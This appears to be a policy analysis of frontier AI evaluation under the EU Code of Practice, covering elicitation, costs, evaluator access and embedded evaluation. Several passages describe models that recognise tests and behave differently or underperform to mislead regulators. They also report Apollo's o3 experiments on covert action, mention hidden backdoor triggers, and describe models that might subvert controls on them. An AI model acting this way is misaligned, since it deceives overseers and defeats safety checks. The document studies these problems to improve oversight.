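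A model's reasoning time also affects its score. Kelly and colleagues compared low and high settings for the effort a model puts into an answer. On their strict 16-attempt measure, the high setting raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 35 to 68 percent, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the setting made a difference of 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on visual ones. Testers therefore cannot apply a standard correction for low effort and have to test the model in question on the relevant kind of task.

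Extra elicitation costs money. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to GPT-6 Astra alone and to a system that academics built around it. The model alone solved seven for $36, and the larger system solved nine for $1,888. A difference of two problems in ten is weak evidence by itself, although the larger system also did better in the previous round. Organised criminals could realistically spend $1,888, so the higher score is the relevant one for a regulator worried about them.

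Refusals can hide ability too. In Humanity's First Exam, safety filters blocked 1.6 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points on the strict measure. Questions about pathogens would presumably trigger more refusals, and an attacker who gets round the filter would not face them. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that has not learned to refuse.

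The Code of Practice requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential attackers could do. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked eight companies' reports against this requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts and tool use, although OpenAI did not say which evaluations some of its methods applied to. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none. They may have used some without reporting it, but without that information a regulator could not have relied on their low scores.

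In the earlier example, suppose that weak elicitation halves the detection rate from 90 to 45 percent and leaves the false alarm rate at 20 percent. A clean result then lowers the chance of danger to only 7.1 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the well-run test, so the regulator learns little from the weaker evaluation.

Testers can also overdo elicitation by adjusting their instructions until they happen to suit the particular questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends tuning the set-up on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and reporting results only for the rest. This protects against inflated scores but makes the results less precise. A test with 100 tasks leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score, and with 25 tasks the margin of error is about plus or minus 20 points.

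### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its instructions suggest that it is being tested. Sometimes it writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and testers can count how often this happens. NAAIMES recommends reporting such cases with the results. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and NAAIMES describes measuring this as an open research problem.

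A model could mislead a regulator by performing badly, or behaving well, only during tests. If one in three of the dangerous models that the test would otherwise catch did this, the detection rate in the example would fall from 90 to 60 percent, and a model that passed would still have a 5.3 percent chance of being dangerous. Adding questions would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

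Testers can run the same task in two versions, one of which looks as much as possible like ordinary use, and compare the results. A large difference would be good evidence that the model reacts to being tested. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Access to the model's internal workings may offer another check.

A model's recognition that it is being tested probably matters most for tests of what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. In a test of ability, recognition distorts the result only if the model deliberately holds back. A model that scores high on a test of hacking skills has those skills whether or not it recognized the test.

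### Capability and risk

Even a perfect evaluation of this kind measures what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A model may know a great deal about toxins yet pose little risk because its safeguards hold or would-be poisoners cannot get the ingredients. A developer could therefore argue that a capability test is unsuitable for assessing systemic risk.

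It is also risky to conclude that an AI system is safe because tests found no dangerous ability. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety arguments often assume that a model which shows no dangerous ability in tests cannot cause harm with that ability, and that evaluators will notice weaker forms of the ability before the dangerous form appears. Both assumptions depend on how well evaluators can measure and predict what models can do.

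Mougan and colleagues answer the developer's objection by arguing that an evaluation has to account for the path from the AI model to the harm. A test result is one input to a model of how the harm would occur, alongside estimates of who might attack, what else attackers would need and how well the safeguards work.

Suppose an attack requires three steps. Of the unaided novices who reach each step, 50 percent complete the first, 10 percent the second and 50 percent the third, so 2.5 percent of those who start complete the whole attack. If an AI model guaranteed success at the first step, 5 percent would complete the attack. If it instead raised the success rate at the second step from 10 to 50 percent, 12.5 percent would. A regulator that can require only one evaluation should choose one that covers the second step, even if a test of the first is easier to run and gives more precise scores.

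The model of harm is also uncertain, because experts may disagree about which step is hardest and estimates of how many people would attempt an attack are partly guesswork. Writing the steps down at least lets the developer dispute a particular assumption and the AI Office explain why a result on one test should affect its view of the risk.

### Who sets the minimum?

Mougan and colleagues leave the minimum level to case-by-case judgment with input from scientists. Developers know their models best, but they pay for the tests and have an interest in a low standard. Scientists can estimate how often a test misses a dangerous model, but their training does not settle how many misses the public should tolerate, which is a question about acceptable risk. The NAAIMES guidance does not settle it either, because it does not cover how to interpret results.

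That leaves the AI Office, which is publicly accountable and must give reasons a court can examine. It could ask its scientific panel to estimate the detection and false alarm rates, hear the developer, and then explain how much uncertainty it will accept for the risk at issue.

Mougan and colleagues set a fairly low standard in their own example, on hacking. They say a test is arguably good enough if it is sufficiently realistic and specific and no early evidence suggests that it lacks sensitivity or rigour. This standard is practical, because few tests could be shown in advance to have all four qualities, but it is lenient on rigour. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems, yet 42 percent contained errors. The AI Office should check a sample of a test's tasks before it presumes that the test is sound.

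The minimum is easier to set if the AI Office starts from the decision it has to make. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that France's institute for AI evaluation recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which results would change the next step. The EU's General Court applied a similar idea in a case about triclosan when it required a realistic possibility that new information would lead to better protection.

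Suppose the AI Office puts the chance of danger at 10 percent and would press for stronger safeguards if it exceeded 20 percent. A flag from the useful test would raise the estimate to 33 percent and change the decision. After the saturated test, the estimate would be either 10.3 or 4.3 percent, so neither result would change the decision. The AI Office would therefore have no good reason to require the saturated test for this purpose, however cheap it is.

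A regulator can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop asking for more precision. Mukundan and colleagues, writing about AI judgments of people, argue that when evidence supports only a range of values, the question is whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. If a model solves between 40 and 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks and the AI Office would want the same safeguards at either figure, the Office does not need 300 more tasks to narrow the range. If it would accept the current safeguards at 40 percent but not at 60, the extra tasks could change its decision, so it has a reason to ask for them.

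## What do evaluations cost in money, staff and time?

Suppose the AI Office wants 300 more hacking tasks in an evaluation. If the tasks already exist, one attempt at each would cost the developer about $3,000, based on the average of $10 per attempt in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute. Writing the tasks first would add more than $1 million if each took a specialist three days at $150 an hour.

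Mougan and colleagues count both development and execution costs as part of an evaluation's burden. Development costs cover designing the evaluation, building its dataset and fitting it to the developer's systems. Execution costs cover the computing power, staff and time needed to run it. Most development costs arise once, while execution costs recur with every model.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assumed a rate of $150 an hour for expert work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The calculations below use the same rate.

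### Building a test

Even a finished benchmark takes work to install. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of running nine agent benchmarks on nine models. Before the team built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, or about $6,000 at METR's rate. Running the cheapest of the nine cost $13 on average.

Much of that week goes into making software work together. AI companies change the interfaces to their models without warning, and one change by OpenAI broke several of the project's agents. Mistakes in the set-up also waste money. Kapoor and colleagues paid to run one agent, then had to discard its results because its instructions contained examples from the test.

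Tests of dangerous abilities need further preparation. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how biologists or security experts first work out which skills an attacker lacks. The developer may also have to prepare a version of its model that rarely refuses requests, sometimes with extra training. The published prices of public benchmarks don't include this work.

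### What the published figures include

Reported costs usually include only the use of the model. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making agent tests cheaper, takes its prices from a public leaderboard. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gathers prices for many benchmarks, but it also promotes a format for sharing results, so it may be biased toward showing high prices. For staff costs, the best starting point is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which uses San Francisco salaries.

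The last three rows of this table are estimates, and the rest are reported costs.

| Evaluation | Cost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmark: 102 data-analysis tasks | $13 on average | Use of the model, one attempt per task (Kapoor and colleagues) |
| Question set: 10 research mathematics problems | $36 | Use of GPT-6 Astra (First Proof); excludes writing the problems |
| Agent benchmark: 300 web-browsing tasks | Over $450 on average | Use of the model, one attempt per task (Kapoor and colleagues) |
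| Agent benchmark: repairing software, with images | Over $2,200 | One pass with the dearest of three models (*EarlyEval*) |
| Agent benchmark: reproducing 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 | Use of the model, rented chips and automatic grading (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*) |
| Human baseline: 71 attempts at AI research tasks | Up to $85,000 | Experts' time only, at $150 an hour |
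| Expert red-teaming: two specialists for three months | About €212,000 | Salaries only, at 2023 rates (The Future Society) |
| Randomised study: 400 novices | About $400,000 | Participants' pay only, in the example below |

The cost of a test depends more on how long a model works on each item than on whether the test is a question set or an agent task. The data-analysis benchmark costs about 13 cents a task, while First Proof's mathematics problems cost $3.60 each.

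The human baseline comes from RE-Bench, a METR test in which experts and AI agents attempt the same seven research problems. Experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. The figure in the table assumes that every attempt took the full eight hours, and it leaves out recruitment and the rented chips, which would add at most about $8,500.

A randomised study, meaning a human uplift study in which chance decides who gets the model, costs more because it needs many people. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

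7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose a study tests whether access to an AI model raises the share of people who complete a laboratory task. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 200 people in each of two groups. If each participant works 40 hours at $25 an hour, both figures chosen for illustration, the 400 participants cost $400,000, excluding the laboratory, materials and supervisors. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent would take only 120 participants and $120,000. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers could run one for every model, but it gives no budget.

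Even the reported figures are hard to compare. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that inconsistent cost accounting distorted comparisons between agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median price of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, and the total for 242 runs at $46,000. Kapoor and colleagues reported a similar total, $40,000, but it comes largely from the same runs, so neither figure confirms the other.

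### Why some evaluations cost so much more than others

The cost of running an automated evaluation is:

tasks × attempts per task × versions tested × (price per attempt + price of grading it)

Because these terms multiply, a modest increase in each can produce a very large bill. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on single attempts at each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that eight attempts at each would have cost about $320,000. A regulator would need those repeated attempts to measure how consistently a safeguard works.

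Longer tasks cost more per attempt. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and developers charge by the token. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that a person could finish in a minute, millions on one that would take an hour and billions on a week's work. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* quotes an AISI paper in which one attempt at a simulated network attack used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and lasted about 10 hours. At that rate, a billion-token attempt would cost about $800, and ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost about $160,000.

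Elicitation also gets more expensive as testers push for higher success rates. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 20 million tokens and the five after that take another 40 million. The extra spending can still matter, because models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens.

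Kapoor and colleagues saw less benefit from spending more. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software scored 40 percent for $1,577, while another scored 42 percent for $171. These results are compatible with AISI's because Kapoor and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and changed how much the models reasoned, whereas AISI let newer models work for much longer on problems where they could check their own progress. AISI also found that extra computing brought no further gains on a test of medical conversations. A developer that objects to a high token limit should therefore show that its own model's score has stopped rising on that kind of task.

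Irregular, which worked with AISI on the hacking study, proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 10 short attempts at $5 each produce one success, the cost per success is $50. If 10 longer attempts at $10 each produce four, it falls to $25. It rises again when a higher token limit mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator can set the limit near the point where cost per success is lowest, although an attacker with plenty of money may be willing to exceed it.

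Grading can cost more than running the test. In the benchmark based on 20 research papers, graders check 8,316 criteria. A small AI model can do this for $66 a paper, or $1,320 in all. A stronger model would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, twice the cost of the agent's own work. Human experts spending two minutes on each criterion would need 277 hours and cost about $41,600. A version of the benchmark that never runs the agent's code halves the cost of the agent's work and cuts grading to $10 a paper, but it provides less evidence that the work is correct.

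### From the price of a run to the total bill

AISI's analysis of hacking ability used 78 tasks. Suppose a developer runs 10 attempts at each task at AISI's average price of $10. It tests its new model, a version that does not refuse requests, and its previous model for comparison. A specialist spends a week setting up the tests, and another reads one in every 20 transcripts, taking half an hour on each.

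| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 78 tasks × 10 attempts × 3 models × $10 | $23,400 |
| Set-up | 40 hours × $150 | $6,000 |
| Reading transcripts | 117 transcripts × 0.5 hours × $150 | $8,775 |
| Total | | $38,175 |

Staff time makes up almost 40 percent of this bill even though the grading is automatic. The price per attempt is also uncertain. AISI's most expensive attempts cost just under $60, and if all 2,340 attempts cost that much, the total would be about $155,000.

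The example assumes that the tasks already exist. Writing 78 of them at three days each would cost another $280,800, over seven times as much as running the evaluation. This cost is the strongest financial reason for a regulator to accept an existing test when it is good enough.

### Waiting time before release

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days. Closer tests of particular dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if the results are worrying. The Forum's members have an interest in short testing periods, so these figures show how long developers test now, which may not be long enough for a thorough test.

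Delaying a release can cost far more than the evaluation. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a week, a two-week wait would cost up to $10 million in sales, compared with $38,175 for the evaluation. The developer can shorten the wait by testing unfinished versions during training, although the Forum says that methods for checking whether those results still apply to the final model are not yet reliable. It can also release the model to a small group of trusted users while testing continues.

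Using more computers can also shorten testing. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for their tests from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines at once. But extra machines don't shorten a single 10-hour attempt or help novices in a randomised study learn laboratory work faster. If the AI Office wants a slow evaluation, it can reduce the burden considerably by asking for it early in the model's development.

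### Compared with training and compliance costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's AI safety law, estimates that a smaller run, at the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, costs in the high tens of millions of dollars.

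If such a run costs $80 million, the hacking evaluation in the example adds 0.05 percent to that cost. Running one evaluation at that price for each of the four risks that the Code of Practice always covers, plus the red-teaming and the randomised study from the first table, would cost roughly $800,000, or 1 percent of the cost of training. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. If training costs fall in proportion, a model at that threshold costs about $8 million to train, and the same evaluations come to 10 percent. Testing that is a minor expense for a leading developer can therefore be a serious one for a company that has just crossed the threshold.

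There appears to be no published estimate of what the Code's safety chapter costs a developer. The closest substitute is The Future Society's analysis from December 2023, which estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's earlier draft of the Act. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules in the final negotiations, and it concluded that the costs were negligible. It assumed that each model at 10^24 operations would need five extra staff for three months, and that larger models would need them for somewhat longer. It added the costs of outside evaluations, documentation and a quality management system. Its figures add up to about €980,000 for a model at 10^25 operations, or 0.42 percent of the investment in the model, and about €1.4 million at 10^26, or 0.07 percent.

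Those percentages are low partly because The Future Society divided by the full price of the chips a developer has to buy, even though the developer can reuse them for later models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated that investment at almost €2 billion. The same compliance cost would be about 2 percent of an $80 million training run. The estimate for in-house evaluations also covers salaries but not computing power, and it leaves out the testing that developers already did voluntarily. On the other hand, The Future Society assumed high salaries and allowed for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first.

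*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a larger figure, the European Commission's forecast that the Act would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission made that forecast for its own legislative proposal, and the figure does not cover general-purpose models.

Forecasts of this kind deserve little trust. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls them "notoriously unreliable". The article includes chatbot estimates of how long a company would need in the first year to comply with a Californian rule on risk assessments. Two of the chatbots estimated 400 to 580 hours, compared with an official estimate of 120. The chatbots' answers are guesses, but the official number is a forecast too. The AI Office could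 get better evidence by asking developers to record the staff hours and computing power each evaluation takes. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers who design evaluations to document the burden in the same way.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance* (2026) predicts that AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper, and suggests that lawmakers could delay certain rules until AI can do most of the work. AI can already do some of the work in testing. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating and other faults, and checked a sample by hand. In the worked example, similar software could reduce the $8,775 spent on reading transcripts, but it would not reduce the wages of people in a randomised study.

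### Costs that fall on other people

The developer's costs do not include the regulator's time, and the more evidence a regulator demands, the more staff time it needs to read it. Suppose three officials spend four weeks examining the evaluations of one model. If 15 developers each release two models a year, the work would take 360 weeks of staff time, or about eight full-time officials, a fifth of the AI Office's enforcement team of 38. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Office's staff are exceptional but "not many", and that urgent deadlines leave nobody to follow the latest developments in AI.

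Outside evaluators are often paid less than their work is worth, or rely on donors. Philanthropic organisations and Princeton University programmes funded the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and OpenAI provided free use of its models. The Future Society points out that academics and non-profits carry out many external evaluations, so the costs of these evaluations are a poor guide to what a commercial tester would charge. If the AI Office treated such work as free, it would underestimate the cost of making the same test compulsory for every developer.

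Relying on donated money also affects which models outsiders examine. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

### Sharing the cost of development

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) calls the cost of extensive safety testing a significant barrier to compliance. He recommends shared infrastructure and open-source tests, so that each developer does not have to build its own. Some of this already exists. AISI's Inspect software runs many evaluations on many companies' models, and the industry consortium MLCommons offers AILuminate, a set of safety tests covering 12 kinds of hazard.

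If ten developers split the cost of writing the 78 hacking tasks, each pays about $28,000 instead of $280,800. Each developer still has to connect the test to its own systems and pay for its own runs.

Testers could also share results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because none of them publishes enough detail for the others to use its results. If the developer shared full transcripts and a record of its set-up, an auditor could check the results and spend its own budget on new tasks.

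Public tests become less useful over time, however. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent got a benchmark's answers online. AILuminate keeps some of its questions private for this reason, and someone has to guard them and write new ones. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and Vanschoren suggests reviewing safety benchmarks every six months. Replacing half of the 78 hacking tasks at each review would cost another $280,800 a year, so a shared test needs ongoing funding in addition to the money to build it.

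## How much access should evaluators get, and what does it reveal?

An evaluation that costs a developer little money can still be a heavy burden if it gives outsiders access to the model and the company. People who examine a model's internal workings may learn how the company built it, which is information that competitors and criminals would like to have. But evaluators who have too little access may conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

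### Three levels of access

The Code of Practice directs signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify which kinds of access suit which tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make the term concrete. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

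| Level | What evaluators can do | Errors it reduces | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: queries only ("black-box") | Question the model before release, including a version that does not refuse; read its reasoning; switch off safety filters | Mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability; missing obvious dangers | Misuse of the unrestricted version; some staff time |
| 2: partial access ("grey-box") | Retrain the model on their own data; see the probability of each word it might produce; see how safety filters respond | Missing abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out; unreliable scores from too few attempts | The model's size and design; ways around its safeguards; more staff time |
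| 3: full access ("white-box") | Read and change the model's internal states; read full internal test reports and details of the training data | Missing hidden abilities or behaviour; accepting a developer's misleading results | Training methods and possibly the model itself; the most staff time |

Even the first level gives evaluators much more access than a paying customer gets. With a customer's account, safety filters can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits may leave too few attempts for a reliable score.

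Letting evaluators see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can make a test far more efficient. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only query the model needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer, while one who can see the probabilities can read off the figure after a single attempt. The advantage shrinks when the model reasons at length first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it wrote in that attempt. The probabilities also help outsiders work out the model's size and parts of its design, which companies keep secret.

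Most of the evidence for the third level comes from models that anyone can download. Researchers with access to these models' internal states found harmful behaviour that queries had missed. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a company's closed model.

More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. A team with five days cannot use thousands of pages of internal documents, and a hidden trigger that the developer doesn't know about won't appear in any document. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

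Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level of access for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for significant jumps in ability, and the third for the largest jumps, when the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. They think leading companies could already offer the second level safely.

The same level number can mean different things in different papers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues but put the model's unedited reasoning in the second level instead of the first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead uses a four-level scale that grades how rigorous an audit is. A regulator that asked for "level 1 access" could therefore fail to get the reasoning it needed.

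### What the AI Office can ask for

None of these scales binds the AI Office. When the Office evaluates a model itself, its access depends on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. Under Article 2, the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It can include source code, the machines that run the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. It can also include all the access the developer's employees have, and the wording does not limit it to that.

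The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. The Commission gives proportionality as one of its reasons for this rule. A developer told to give "full access" for a test of hacking ability could not say which part was excessive. But if the decision listed 30 days of queries to a version of the model that does not refuse requests, plus a copy of the weights, the developer could object that the copy is unnecessary because the test needs only queries. A judge could also compare each item with the objective. Officials who later wanted more access would apparently have to request it in a decision too, and give reasons.

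Article 2 does not expressly require the Commission to explain why lighter access would not be enough, so on that point a developer would have to rely on the general principle of proportionality.

The rules also protect the evaluation from the developer. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the work, and the decision can set a minimum connection speed. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions and train its next model on them. But logs help developers detect theft, and Charnock and colleagues recommend them as a safeguard. The Commission could meet both concerns by keeping its own logs and letting an independent expert inspect them if the developer suspected a leak.

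### When a model recognises the test

The best argument for looking inside a model is that it may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes two experiments it ran with OpenAI on a model called o3. The model acted covertly 13.2 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 24.2 percent when the researchers deleted the reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test. In the reverse experiment, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Evaluators who can only send queries could not have run either experiment, because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

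Evaluators who read only a model's reasoning can miss signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview and found such signs in 6.5 percent of cases where the model did not write that it was being tested. It did write this in 0.8 percent of cases. On those figures, an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have found about one case in nine. Another of Anthropic's methods found unwritten signs 16 percent of the time. These methods are uncertain because nobody knows for sure what a model recognises, so their results cannot be checked against a correct answer.

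Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume that a model's recognition of a test always distorts query-only results, and that they should get access to the model's internal states by default wherever they can reasonably suspect such recognition. This is reasonable for tests of what a model tends to do, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a high score on a test of ability is evidence of that ability whether or not the model recognised the test. Apollo also has an interest in this conclusion, since wider access would benefit its own work.

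Apollo also proposes an option that requires less access. Some developers can dampen the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and they could offer outside evaluators a version of the model with the same control. An evaluator could then compare the model's behaviour with and without the dampening, without access to the weights. They would still need a way to check that the control worked as the developer described.

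### The danger of a leak

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and accounts that stay open after the evaluation ends. The list is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

The expected loss from even a small risk of theft can exceed the direct cost of a test. If giving evaluators a copy of the weights raised the chance of theft by one in 1,000, the expected loss on a model that cost $80 million to train would be $80,000. That is about twice the $38,175 that the hacking evaluation in the previous section would cost. The public would also bear some of the harm, because thieves could run the model without its safety filters.

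Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, however. The developer can keep them on its own servers and let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box methods through an API. It can also give evaluators temporary accounts and limit each person to the information they need. Charnock and colleagues warn that these protections take up security staff's time, which may be scarce, and that evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce the work.

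### Evaluators inside the company

Some questions concern the company as much as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is too late for some dangers. A model might do harm while the company is still using it internally, months before release. The danger may also depend on whether the company monitors every use of the model, which evaluators can't determine by querying the model.

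The proposed solution is embedded evaluation, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* describes as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators this kind of access to their training, testing and deployment.

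More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded that month with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they publish, and no payment may depend on their findings.
- Each company should host several evaluation organisations with different expertise.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
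- Companies should not be able to retaliate, and evaluators' funding should survive an unflattering report.
- Access should match that of senior employees who do comparable work, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Under Apollo's principles, evaluators should spend their time trying to verify or disprove a claim the developer makes about safety. This also helps with proportionality, because a specific claim limits what evaluators have to see. If a company claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, evaluators need the monitoring records but have no obvious reason to read the recipe for the model's training data.

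Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo and OpenAI agreed limits on access, which Apollo may describe publicly. At the $150 an hour used in the previous section, the team's time would be worth about $610,000, more than any single evaluation in that section's table of costs.

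The AI Office does not require embedded evaluation. It plans an online workshop in January 2027 on who should do such work, what they should see, for how long, and when a developer may remove or delay findings. In its invitation, the Commission cites the open letter and a white paper by GovAI, a research organisation, as examples of the approach. It also asks which risks embedded evaluators are best placed to assess, and which systems they would be unlikely to assess adequately.

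### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already shows what inside access can add. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has tested for them.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. At $150 an hour, their time would be worth about $165,000.

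METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation gave 1.9. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. METR reached these conclusions without unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

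METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, it added that exceeding a factor of two "seems plausible" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

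The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe which important evidence was missing. But the choice of method can change the result from 1.1 to 2.9, so outsiders need the data to judge whether METR chose well.

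Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement on the grounds that some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore shows it to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. The AI Office would not face quite the same problem, because officials can read business secrets under a duty of confidentiality.

METR could have made some of its findings without a team inside the company. Anyone with both versions of the risk report could have noticed the difference in wording, and the AI Office could get the private version through a request for information. Anthropic could also have sent the benchmark scores as files. Being inside probably helped most with the interviews, and with follow-up questions when the first data had several possible explanations.

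For an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment covered one month, and METR says that, apart from cases noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Comparing the two projects shows that deeper access may produce findings that are harder for the public to check, but it doesn't show that lighter access works as well, because the projects addressed different questions.

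### Are the evaluators independent?

Deep access is worth less if people do not trust those who receive it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum are too close to the industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. METR's own test for conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test and asks how people would react to similar ties in the oil industry.

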